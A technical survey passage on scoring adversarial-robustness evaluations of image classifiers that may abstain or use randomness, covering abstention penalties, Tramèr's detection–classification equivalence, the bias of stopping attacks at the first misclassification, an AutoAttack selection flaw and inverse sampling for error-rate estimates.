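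When a human may not have time to take over, an abstention can be as dangerous as a wrong answer, and the error rule is the better choice. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then cannot determine how to react, so a human has to step in. Addepalli and colleagues add that at high speed the driver may not be able to take control quickly enough.

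Whether a content filter's abstention should count as a failure depends on what the filter does with the picture. If it holds back every picture on which it abstains, a banned photograph stays offline and the abstention is safe. If it lets such pictures through, the attacker gains as much from an abstention as from a wrong label.

Some attackers try to make the defence abstain. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) considers an adversary who interferes with the training of a certified classifier and then triggers its abstentions. Each abstention sends the input to a fallback, and where resources are limited, the fallback either performs worse or leaves the system unavailable. For example, enough abstentions will overwhelm a team of human reviewers. The safe rule would count each of these abstentions as a success for the defence.

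One study may need more than one convention for handling abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether randomized smoothing can protect private information that a classifier's answers would otherwise leak. It reports abstentions when measuring the certified guarantee, since hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When measuring resistance to actual attacks, it makes the classifier name a class every time, so that an attack can't fail merely because the classifier abstained.

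### Charging for needless abstentions

Under the safe rule alone, a classifier that abstains on every input is perfectly robust. The usual remedy is to charge for abstentions on unaltered inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, builds the charge into the definition of an error. Writing $f(x)$ for the classifier's output, $\bot$ for an abstention and $y$ for the true class, he defines the robust risk with detection as

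$$R_{\text{det}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y,\ \text{or some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big].$$

A picture counts in the defence's favour only if the classifier gets the unaltered version right and never names a wrong class for an altered version, so a classifier that always abstains has a risk of 100%. In the example of 100 pictures, if the defence abstains on the unaltered versions of 8 of the 85 pictures that the safe rule accepted, its score falls from 85% to 77%.

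Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, score abstentions the same way in a theoretical setting. A learner receives a stream of inputs without being told which are random draws from one distribution, as most are, and which were chosen by an adversary. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only on a random draw. They proved that, even for some very simple learning problems, the expected number of errors over $T$ rounds must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner doesn't know the distribution. Earlier work showed that a learner with full access to the distribution can limit the growth to $\log T$. So when needless abstentions count as errors, the option to abstain does not remove the difficulty of telling an attack from an ordinary input.

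Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that limited abstentions only at entry. In it, a model labels each photograph "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. To enter, a model had to classify at least 80% of a private set of unaltered photographs correctly, and it could abstain on the rest. After that, it could abstain on any picture an attacker submitted. Attackers could see the model's full code and submit any picture, not only slightly altered ones, as long as every human judge agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake broke the defence, and the first model to survive 90 days would win the main prize.

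An entry requirement is cruder than Tramèr's definition. A model that abstains on 1% of ordinary photographs and one that abstains on 19% both pass, and the contest then treats them alike, although the second will avoid mistakes more easily. The same problem affects comparisons between papers. Chen and colleagues set each defence's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures it would have classified correctly. Addepalli and colleagues allowed such rejections to reach 10% of all unaltered pictures. A larger allowance permits more abstentions under attack, so scores under the safe rule are comparable only if the allowance is the same.

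### Pictures that have barely changed

Even with this penalty, a defence loses nothing by abstaining once a picture differs slightly from the original. On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits and reached a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's definition. But for 99.3% of the digits, Chen and colleagues found an alteration no larger than 0.02 that made it abstain.

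A defence can abstain on most inputs even without an attacker. Addepalli and colleagues added random noise of 1/255, about what a slightly dirty camera might produce, to CIFAR-10 pictures. CCAT rejected 78.6% of them, while an ordinary undefended network classified 92.4% correctly.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the cost of an abstention depend on the size of the alteration. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they define the robust error with rejection as

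$$R(\alpha) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \alpha\varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \neq y,\ \text{or some } x'' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big].$$

For perturbations up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, the classifier must output the right class. For perturbations between $\alpha\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, it may also abstain. The definition reduces to the error rule at $\alpha = 1$ and to Tramèr's definition at $\alpha = 0$. The paper that proposes this definition recommends plotting the results for all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, because users disagree about where abstaining becomes acceptable.

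They also allow a penalty that shrinks gradually with distance. The penalty for abstaining on a picture at distance $r$ might be $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^t$, which is 1 for an unaltered picture and falls to 0 at the limit $\varepsilon$, faster for larger $t$. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and a classifier is right on all alterations of a picture up to 2/255 but abstains on larger ones. The attacker's best alteration is just above 2/255, where the penalty is about 0.56 if $t = 2$ and 0.32 if $t = 4$. If abstentions count as errors only within the first tenth of the limit, the penalty is zero. Any such loss, averaged over the test set, is a weighted average of $R(\alpha)$, so readers can calculate it from the curve for the penalties they choose.

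These penalties for abstaining changed the results considerably. On MNIST with alterations limited to 0.3, CCAT's loss was 0.168 when only abstentions on unaltered digits counted as errors, and 0.926 when abstentions on alterations up to 0.015 counted too. Chen and colleagues' own defence, which searches a small neighbourhood of each picture and abstains if the predicted class changes anywhere there, had a loss of 0.039 in both cases. But under the gradual penalty at $t = 2$, its loss was 0.133, against 0.075 for an adversarially trained network that abstained when its confidence was low. Their defence tends to reject strongly altered digits, and the gradual penalty still adds some loss for those rejections.

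Smaller penalties for abstaining on larger alterations make sense for accidental noise, which is usually small, and for pictures that no current classifier could label reliably. They fit less well when the attacker wants to cause abstentions, because the attacker will use the largest alteration allowed, for which abstaining carries no penalty. If denial of service is a concern, the evaluator should use the error rule up to the full limit.

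### What a claim based on rejection implies

Many researchers have assumed that detecting an altered picture is easier than classifying it. Tramèr proved that the two tasks are equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Suppose a detector, meaning a classifier that may abstain, is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ by his definition. One can turn it into a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$:

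1. Run the detector on the possibly altered picture $x'$. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it abstains, search all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one on which it does not abstain, and return the class it names there. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a picture $x$, and $x'$ is an altered version at a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector classifies it correctly. Anything the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector never assigns a wrong class within that distance of $x$, so the answer is right.

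The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that abstains whenever another picture within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different class. If an attacker moves $x$ by $\varepsilon$, the midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both pictures, and the classifier labels it correctly. Any wrong label on the altered picture therefore differs from the label at the midpoint, so the detector abstains. It also abstains on unaltered pictures close to a boundary between classes. Chen and colleagues later proved a more general result for two classes that lets the width of the rejected zone vary. If the zone is half the limit and abstentions count as errors only on unaltered pictures, their result gives the same factor of two.

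Readers can use this result to check a claim that rests on rejection by halving the distance and comparing the claimed accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifier. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For one detector, the claimed accuracy was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of the 14 papers reported tests against only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the defences.

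Tramèr's argument does not prove that those claims were false. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so a detector could be as good as claimed without giving anyone a usable classifier. He considered this unlikely, because the evidence suggested that robust classifiers were limited by training data, not computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Certified defences, whose figures are proven, fit the predicted factor of two closely. The best certified classifier he cites reached 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

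His proof is for deterministic detectors, though he notes that it extends to random ones. This is easiest to see if the attacker knows the seed, since the detector is deterministic once the seed is fixed. If the detector draws fresh noise on every query, a rare wrong draw could make the search in step 2 return the wrong class, because the search calls the detector many times.

### Abstentions and repeated tries

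Fresh noise also complicates the scoring rules, because each try is another chance to abstain. Suppose a defence answers a picture correctly with probability $p_c = 0.95$, abstains with probability $p_a = 0.04$ and answers wrongly with probability $p_w = 0.01$. Over $N$ draws, the error rule uses the probability that all are correct, $p_c^N$ as before, while the safe rule uses the probability that none is wrong, $(1 - p_w)^N$.

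| Tries | All correct | None wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The two rules differ by four percentage points with one try and by about 30 with ten. With ten tries, most of the apparent failures under the error rule are single abstentions among the ten draws, which may do no harm. The answered-only rule also has to specify how to score a picture when only some of its draws are abstentions. If a picture counts as correct when all ten draws are correct, counts as wrong when any draw is wrong, and is otherwise left out, the expected score over many such pictures is 86%.

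What the system does after an abstention matters here too. If it does nothing, an attacker who keeps resending the picture will eventually get a wrong answer. If it blocks the sender at the first abstention, the attacker succeeds only if a wrong answer comes before any abstention. The probability of that is 1% for one try and about 8% for ten, and it never exceeds

$$\frac{p_w}{p_w + p_a} = \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 20\%,$$

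however many tries the attacker had planned. An abstention can therefore protect the system against later tries as well as the current one. But honest users whose pictures had the same $p_a$ would lose access after 25 queries on average.

Brown and colleagues' contest would have been very hard for a nondeterministic model to win. Each team could submit ten attacks a day, or 900 over 90 days. If each attack had a 0.001 probability of causing a confident mistake, a team that submitted all 900 would have a 59% chance of breaking the model. The organisers also planned to rerun all the failed attacks before awarding the prize, which would give each one another chance to succeed against a nondeterministic model.

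Addepalli and colleagues met the same problem when they restarted an attack ten times from different random points. Restarts are meant to test whether a better starting point produces a more damaging picture, but with fresh noise each time they also give the defence ten chances to fail by luck. The team observed that even an unaltered picture is likely to be rejected at least once if the classifier evaluates it often enough. Whenever they ran a series of attacks on the same picture, they therefore used a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack. On CIFAR-10, the answered-only accuracy was 67.9% with one start and 67.7% with ten, so the restarts found almost nothing new.

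Fixing the noise was a sound way to test the attack, but the resulting score applies to a defence with fixed noise. Addepalli and colleagues mention that a deployed system could choose its noise vectors in advance and reuse them, in which case the score would apply. If the deployed system draws new noise for every query, the evaluator also needs to submit the finished pictures repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, and count the abstentions and errors.

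### Attacks aimed at the wrong event

Most standard attacks only try to stop the model from choosing the true class. If the defence has a special output for catching altered pictures, the easiest way to do that may be to trigger that output, and the attack will then stop before it causes a harmful error.

Dummy classes are a clear example, although the defence that uses them is deterministic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave a network two outputs for each class, such as "ship" and "dummy ship". They trained it to prefer "ship" for ordinary pictures of ships and "dummy ship" for altered ones. A separate step translates "dummy ship" back into "ship" before the system answers.

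Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed why standard attacks misjudge this defence. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for output $i$, with $K$ real classes, and let $y + K$ be the dummy partner of the true class $y$. AutoAttack looks for a picture with

$$z_y < \max_{i \neq y} z_i,$$

which holds as soon as "dummy ship" beats "ship". A harmful error requires some other class to beat both:

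$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

An evaluator who reads the network's raw output will record "dummy ship" as a successful attack and underestimate the defence, because the user would have seen the correct answer. If the evaluator translates the output first, they will record a failed attack and overestimate the defence, because the attack never targeted "truck".

Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores of "ship" and "dummy ship" together, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10, the best-scoring version of the defence had a robust accuracy of 58.6% under AutoAttack. The new attack reduced this to 32.0% with 100 steps, and to 29.5% with 1,000 steps and specific target classes. A chart in the same paper shows a similar drop, from 56.8% under AutoAttack to 26.4% under the longer attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues had measured 46.7% under AutoAttack for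 the same kind of network without dummy classes. The dummy classes had seemed to add 12 percentage points of robustness under AutoAttack, but the longer attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 17 points below that 46.7%.

Abstentions can misdirect an attack in the same way, as Addepalli and colleagues' results for AWP show. Under five standard attacks, four of which resemble those in AutoAttack, AWP was always correct on 44.1% of the pictures and wrong at least once on 25.5%. They then replaced two of the five with three attacks that maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one. AWP was still always correct on 44.1% of the pictures, but it was now wrong at least once on 39.1%. The standard attacks had already pushed these extra pictures away from the correct answer, but only as far as an abstention. The error-rule score is the same for both sets of attacks, while the safe-rule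 score falls from 75% to 61%.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by designing separate attacks for the two events. To force an abstention, they lowered the network's confidence in every class. To force a wrong answer that the defence would accept, they raised its confidence in one wrong class, both on the altered picture and on the neighbouring picture that the defence uses as a check. Addepalli and colleagues also tested both kinds of attack on FLSS, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attack that spread the votes as evenly as possible made the defence reject 50.8% of the pictures but caused wrong answers on only 8.6%. Their six main attacks, which aimed at errors, caused wrong answers on 33.1%.

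The evaluator should therefore report the correct, wrong and abstained shares separately for each attack and for unaltered pictures. At least one attack should aim for wrong answers that the defence accepts. If abstentions could do harm, another should try to cause them. With the three shares from one attack, a reader can apply any of the scoring rules. Shares pooled from several attacks need more care, because a picture can be rejected under one attack and misclassified under another. For FLSS on the full CIFAR-10 test set, the shares of pictures that were always correct, wrong at least once and rejected at least once add up to 124%.

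All these shares also depend on the threshold at which the defence abstains, so testing one threshold may not be enough. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared adversarially trained networks across all thresholds and found that higher robust accuracy did not reliably bring better abstentions. With the risk of error held at 5%, networks trained with three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Those figures come from AutoAttack, which does not aim for confident mistakes, so an attack that did might reduce them further.

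## How does stopping at the first misclassification bias the result?

Attacks such as PGD alter a picture step by step, and many attack programs check after each step whether the classifier now gets it wrong. If so, the program saves the picture, records a success and moves on to the next one. This rule, called first-misclassification stopping, saves time and usually doesn't change the measured robust accuracy of a deterministic classifier. For a nondeterministic defence, it makes the measured accuracy too low if the evaluator counts the wrong answer that ended the search, and often too high if they run the saved picture through the defence again.

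### Why deterministic classifiers are unaffected

A deterministic classifier that misclassifies a picture once will misclassify it every time. The picture saved when the search stops is therefore certain to work, and further steps could only replace it with another working picture. Counting successes during the search also gives the same result as re-testing the saved pictures afterwards. Sharad and colleagues likewise note that, in their game, submitting candidates one at a time to a deterministic classifier is equivalent to handing over a finished set.

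The rule can bias the result even here if the saved pictures are meant for a different classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found this problem with SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. SODEF's developers had run AutoAttack on the original network and tried the resulting pictures on SODEF. But AutoAttack doesn't try to make the network more confident in a wrong answer, and it returns the original picture if no attack succeeds. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, SODEF was 60.9% accurate against these transferred pictures. When the team ran a version of PGD for 100 steps on every picture and transferred the results, accuracy fell to 52.2%. The original network scored 53.9% under AutoAttack, so SODEF had seemed to add seven points of robustness when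 it had probably added none.

Each draw of a nondeterministic defence is like a slightly different classifier, so if one draw only just misclassifies a picture, the next may not misclassify it.

### Counting chance errors as successes

Suppose a defence never abstains, and let $q = 1 - p_c$ be the probability that a draw on a given picture is wrong. The picture changes during the search, so write $q_t$ for its value at step $t$. If the program checks one draw at each of $T$ steps and records a success at the first error, the probability of a recorded success is

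$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - q_t).$$

If the attack has no effect, $q_t$ stays at its value $q$ for the unaltered picture, and the probability of at least one misclassification in $T$ steps is $1 - (1-q)^T$. With $p_c = 0.99$ and 100 steps, this is 63%. An evaluator testing a set of such pictures would report a robust accuracy of 37%, even though the attack changed nothing and the defence classifies each picture correctly 99% of the time.

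| Error rate of the unaltered picture | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Taking the worst result over several attacks or restarts has the same effect. Suppose four attacks each produce a picture that fools the defence on 10% of draws, and the evaluator runs each picture once. The defence will misclassify at least one of the four 34% of the time. With ten restarts of each attack, it will misclassify at least one of the 40 pictures 98.5% of the time, even though each picture still fools it on only 10% of draws. Addepalli and colleagues fixed their noise vectors for this reason when they ran a series of attacks on one picture.

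The bias grows with the effort put into the attack. For a deterministic classifier, robust accuracy falls after adding steps or restarts only if the extra search finds new adversarial examples. For a nondeterministic defence, if the evaluator counts any wrong draw as a successful attack, accuracy may fall simply because the defence had more chances to make a mistake. The resulting figure understates single-try robustness, often severely.

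### Saving a picture that was wrong by luck

An evaluator can avoid crediting chance errors by saving the picture that ended the search and scoring it on a new draw. But the saved picture is often a poor one, because the defence can misclassify a picture on one draw long before that picture fools it reliably. By stopping there, the search misses the better pictures that later steps would have produced.

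The probability that the search stops at step $t$ is the probability that step $t$ gives an error and no earlier step did. The saved picture then fools a fresh draw with probability $q_t$. If the search is long enough to be almost certain of stopping, the saved picture's expected error rate is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t \cdot q_t \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} (1 - q_s).$$

Suppose the attack works well and raises the error rate by 0.6 percentage points at each step, from 0.6% at step 1 to 60% at step 100. About half of the searches stop by step 15, when the error rate is only 9%. Averaged over all searches, the saved picture fools a fresh draw 9.5% of the time. The same attack on the same defence can therefore give three very different results:

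| What the evaluator scores | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The wrong answer that stopped the search | about 0% |
| The saved picture, on a fresh draw | 90% |
| The picture from step 100, on a fresh draw | 40% |

Only the last row measures how well the defence resists a single try with the best picture this attack can make. Counting the misclassification that stopped the attack makes the defence look useless, while re-testing the saved picture makes it look strong.

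*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), an attack on purification defences, treats each classification as a random event with some probability of being correct. One wrong answer doesn't show that this probability is low, so the attack keeps optimising every picture at every step, including those the defence has just misclassified.

### The selection step in AutoAttack

AutoAttack's "rand" version, designed for nondeterministic defences, averages gradients over several draws. Nie and colleagues noticed that it sometimes left DiffPure with a higher accuracy than the standard version did, even though the standard version isn't designed for nondeterministic defences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* and found a flaw in how the rand version chooses the final picture.

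AutoAttack picks its final image from the original and the results of its attacks. The rand version accepted a candidate as soon as the defence misclassified it on one random draw. Croce and Hein's paper described a safer procedure, which kept the attack that did best on average over five runs, but the published code didn't use it at this step.

Suppose the defence always classifies the unaltered picture correctly. One attack finds a weak picture that fools it on 20% of draws, and a second attack finds a strong picture that fools it on 70%. If the program checks each picture once, in that order, it accepts the weak picture 20% of the time, without running the second attack. It accepts the strong picture 56% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the defence classifies both correctly, so the program discards the strong picture and returns the original. On a fresh draw, the defence classifies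 the returned picture correctly 57% of the time, compared with only 30% for the strong picture.

Liu and colleagues changed the program to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They tested the change on CIFAR-10 with DiffPure and two purifiers of their own that use smaller diffusion models. The DDPM purifier adds random noise before and during purification, while the DDIM purifier adds it only before. For comparison, they ran 20 steps of PGD with gradients averaged over ten draws. The table gives robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

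| Defence | AutoAttack rand, original | AutoAttack rand, corrected | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM purifier | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM purifier | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. With L2 alterations, the drop was about 5 points for DiffPure and 6 for the DDIM purifier, but less than one point for the DDPM purifier. Before the correction, the suite of attacks did worse than plain PGD in five of the six comparisons. Afterwards, it did better in four and slightly worse for DiffPure under both limits. On the DDPM purifier, the corrected suite took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD.

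Liu and colleagues present the 20 draws in the corrected test as a way to choose a picture, but Kassis and colleagues describe the protocol as counting an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final picture leads to an error. That rule measures twenty-try robustness, so it would lower accuracy even if the choice of picture stayed the same. Kassis and colleagues applied it with their own, more accurate gradients and reported 30.86% accuracy for DiffPure, which they compare directly with Liu and colleagues' 56.25%. If the 56.25% came from single draws, part of that 25-point difference is due to scoring, not better gradients.

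The official AutoAttack code seems to have kept the flaw for some time. Liu and colleagues named the exact version they examined. According to ecosyste.ms' *fra31/auto-attack* (2020), a catalogue entry for the project, that version was still current in August 2025, and a check that September found no changes since May 2024. The corrected program is in a separate GitHub repository, *ADDT/Fixed AutoAttack*, which accompanies Liu and colleagues' paper. A paper that reports results from "AutoAttack rand" should therefore state which program it used.

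### Re-testing DiffAttack's pictures

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) separate the attack from the scoring. Their program, MEFA, saves the altered pictures, and a second program reruns them through the defence as many times as the evaluator chooses. They warn that reporting success from the "first broken state", the first version of a picture that the defence misclassifies, can overstate how well an attack works.

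To show why, they plotted the attack's loss over its steps for one picture. The loss levelled off after about 20 steps. The first misclassification came earlier, when the loss was much lower, so the picture at that step was still much weaker than the strongest one the attack would find. This matches the worked example above, but one picture can't show how common the pattern is.

They then re-tested DiffAttack with their scoring program. They scored each saved picture once with a single purification and once by averaging the network's outputs over 50 purifications, which gives a nearly deterministic answer. The table compares the results with the accuracies *DiffAttack* reported and with the results of MEFA's own attack.

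| Defence and attack | One draw | Average of 50 draws | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% | 46.88% |
| DiffPure, MEFA | 45.69% | 42.75% | |
| DDPM purifier, DiffAttack | 64.70% | 67.65% | 54.69% |
| DDPM purifier, MEFA | 40.20% | 35.29% | |

With one draw, DiffPure's accuracy after re-testing was 9 points higher than reported, and with 50 draws it was 15 points higher. These gaps do not isolate the bias from counting early errors, because the two teams used different samples of pictures. Du and colleagues picked 510 CIFAR-10 pictures at random. All six robust accuracies that *DiffAttack* reports for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 are exact multiples of 1/64, so they may rest on as few as 64 pictures. If so, the standard error of the reported 46.88% would be about six points, and chance could explain much of the gap with one draw.

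The cause is also uncertain. DiffAttack keeps searching after a misclassification, so its final pictures should not be the first ones the defence misclassified. But a program that keeps searching can still count any wrong answer along the way as a success, and that alone would make the reported accuracy too low. Differences between the two teams' implementations could also have contributed.

Du and colleagues' comparison of one draw with 50 on the same 510 pictures is more informative. With 50 draws, accuracy rose against DiffAttack but fell against MEFA. Averaging many draws, like voting, mostly settles on the more common answer, so many of the DiffAttack pictures that fooled a single draw must have done so partly by luck. This doesn't show that stopping too early made them weak, because accuracy rises in the same way against any weak attack. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy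 against MEFA also rose, from 70.00% with one draw to 77.65% with 50.

### Estimating an error rate from the first error

Stopping at the first error also causes bias when the picture doesn't change. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the error rate $q$ of a finished picture and runs the defence on it until the first mistake, on draw $T$. The obvious estimate of $q$ is $1/T$, or 5% if the first error comes on draw 20. On average, $1/T$ is too high.

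The probability that the first error comes on draw $t$ is $(1-q)^{t-1}q$, so the mean of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t}\, q(1-q)^{t-1} = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-q)^t}{t} = \frac{q \ln(1/q)}{1-q}.$$

The last step uses the series $\sum x^t/t = -\ln(1-x)$ with $x = 1-q$. For a true error rate of 5%, the mean estimate is 15.8%, more than three times the true rate. For 1% it is 4.7%, and for 50% it is 69%. The bias comes from early errors. With $q = 5\%$, one run in twenty ends on the first draw and gives an estimate of 100%, and long runs cannot balance this because no estimate can fall below zero.

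The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945. The evaluator chooses a number $r$ of at least 2, continues until the $r$-th error, and uses the estimate

$$\hat{q} = \frac{r-1}{T-1},$$

where $T$ is now the draw on which the $r$-th error occurs. For example, if the fifth error comes on draw 81, the estimate is 4/80, or 5%. The stopping rule guarantees that the last draw is an error, so that draw says nothing about the rate, and the formula leaves it out of both counts.

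To see that the estimate is unbiased, note that the $r$-th error falls on draw $t$ with probability $\binom{t-1}{r-1}q^r(1-q)^{t-r}$. Multiplying by $(r-1)/(t-1)$ turns the binomial coefficient into $\binom{t-2}{r-2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{q}] = q \sum_{t=r}^{\infty} \binom{t-2}{r-2}\, q^{r-1}(1-q)^{t-r} = q.$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that the $(r-1)$-th error falls on draw $t-1$, and these probabilities add up to 1. With $r = 1$, the formula gives zero for any $T$ above 1, so a single error isn't enough.

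Haldane's method, inverse sampling, is useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether errors will be common or rare. It takes $r/q$ draws on average, so it uses fewer draws on pictures that fail more often. If the budget is fixed, it is simpler to set the number of draws beforehand and divide the number of errors by it, which also gives an unbiased estimate.

Pooling the first errors of many pictures creates a different problem. Suppose half the pictures have an error rate of 50% and the other half 1%, for an average of 25.5%. The first error takes two draws on average for a picture in the first half and 100 for one in the second, or 51 overall. Dividing total errors by total draws would therefore give about 2%, because the pictures with the 1% rate supply nearly all the draws. The evaluator should estimate each picture's rate separately and then average the rates.

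None of these formulas applies to the step at which an attack first succeeded. The attack kept changing the picture during the search, so the number of steps does not estimate the error rate of any one picture.

### When every draw is a real attempt

Stopping at the first error is the right rule if every draw in the search is an attempt on the real system and the attacker needs only one success. On a login screen, for example, a chance error lets the intruder in just as a reliable one does. The simplest case is Lucas and colleagues' persistent attacker, who resends one picture until the defence fails. The rule also fits an attacker who alters the picture between submissions and stops as soon as one gets through.

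Stopping at the first misclassification measures a form of N-try robustness in which the picture may change between tries, and $N$ must count every draw. Kassis and colleagues ran up to 100 attack steps on each picture, tested ten purifications at each step, and stopped as soon as one led to an error. A picture that survives this test has withstood 1,000 draws. If its error rate were 0.1% at every step, it would survive the ten draws of a single step 99% of the time but all 1,000 only 37% of the time. The 17% they report for DiffPure is therefore robustness against up to 1,000 draws.

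Kassis and colleagues' point about filters that allow unlimited resubmission is a good argument for allowing 1,000 tries, but it doesn't make the draws in their search real attempts. Their attack needs gradients, which a spam filter doesn't return, so the attacker must run the search on a private copy of the defence. A misclassification by the copy doesn't help the attacker unless they also send each intermediate picture to the real filter.

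An attacker with a private copy and 1,000 submissions would usually do better to finish the search, then send the strongest picture repeatedly. To measure the threat from this attacker, the evaluator should let the search finish and compute N-try robustness on the final picture, with $N$ set to the number of live submissions. Draws used in the search don't count towards $N$.

### Searching, choosing and scoring on separate draws

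For a white-box attack on a nondeterministic defence, the evaluator can avoid both errors with a procedure in four steps:

1. Search for a fixed number of steps without stopping at a wrong draw. Save the final picture, or the one with the highest loss, from every attack and restart.
2. Run each saved candidate on the same number of draws, for instance 20, and choose the one that the defence gets wrong most often.
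3. Score the chosen picture on fresh draws that played no part in the search or the choice.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on unaltered pictures as a control.

It may not matter much which late picture the search saves. Against DiffPure, Du and colleagues saved the final picture from ordinary PGD and the highest-loss picture from the version of PGD in AutoAttack. With 50 purifications per picture, the defence's accuracy was 41.76% against ordinary PGD and 42.75% against the AutoAttack version.

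Stopping early saves time. Kassis and colleagues report that their program ran up to 41 times faster when it could stop early, which helped them average gradients over as many as 128 draws. A compromise is to stop only when a large share of the draws at one step are misclassified. A rule that requires 15 errors in 20 draws will almost never stop at a picture with an error rate of 10%, but it can still stop too soon at one with a higher error rate. A search that hovers around an error rate of 50% for 100 steps has an 88% chance of meeting the condition at least once, so the 15 errors shouldn't serve as the final score.

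The third step needs new draws for the same reason. Choosing the candidate with the most errors favours pictures that were both good and lucky. Suppose a search yields 100 candidates that all have an error rate of 20%, and the evaluator runs each one 20 times. The luckiest will have an apparent error rate of about 44%, which will fall back to 20% on new draws. The effect is smaller with only a few candidates, but it always favours the attack.

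Carlini and colleagues set a similar standard when they advise attackers to find pictures that still fool the defence when it draws new random numbers. They expect this to be feasible in many cases, because a picture that consistently fools the defence over a moderate number of random choices will often fool it on others too, even if there are enormously many possibilities. Re-testing a picture with new random numbers checks whether it meets this standard.

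Re-testing takes little time compared with the attack. For a purifier based on an energy-based model, which takes 1,500 small steps to clean each picture, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per picture to score a saved example and 13 minutes to run the standard evaluation. Saved pictures also let other researchers check a published result without repeating the attack.

For the control, the evaluator sets the size limit to zero, so that the search can only return the original picture, and keeps the same scoring rule and number of steps, restarts and draws. If the procedure is sound, the single-try score will match the defence's ordinary accuracy, apart from sampling error. If the program counts errors made during the search, the score will be lower. In the earlier example with $p_c = 0.99$ and 100 steps, it would be 37% instead of 99%.

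An N-try score also needs a control with the same number of tries. Kassis and colleagues compare their result for up to 1,000 tries with accuracy on unattacked pictures with one draw each. In Wang and colleagues' test, DiffPure failed on almost a quarter of unaltered pictures within ten draws, so unattacked accuracy would probably be much lower with 1,000 draws than with one. Part of the fall to 17% would then be due to repetition alone.

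The control cannot show that a search stopped too early, because with a limit of zero there is no stronger picture to find. The evaluator can check for this by continuing some searches past the first error, then comparing the picture saved at that error with the later one on the same number of fresh draws. If the later picture fools the defence much more often, stopping early made the defence look stronger than it is.

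## How many draws are needed, and how should the uncertainty be reported?

Measured robust accuracy varies with the pictures tested and with the random draws made on each one. More draws per picture reduce only the variation from the draws, so an evaluator with limited computing time has to choose between testing more pictures and running each one more often.

### More pictures or more draws

Suppose an evaluator attacks $S$ pictures, runs the defence $n$ times on each finished one, and estimates single-try robustness by the share of correct draws. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $p_c$ from picture to picture, and let $v$ be the average of $p_c(1-p_c)$, which measures how much the draws on one picture vary. If the pictures are a random sample and the draws are independent, then

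$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_1) = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right).$$

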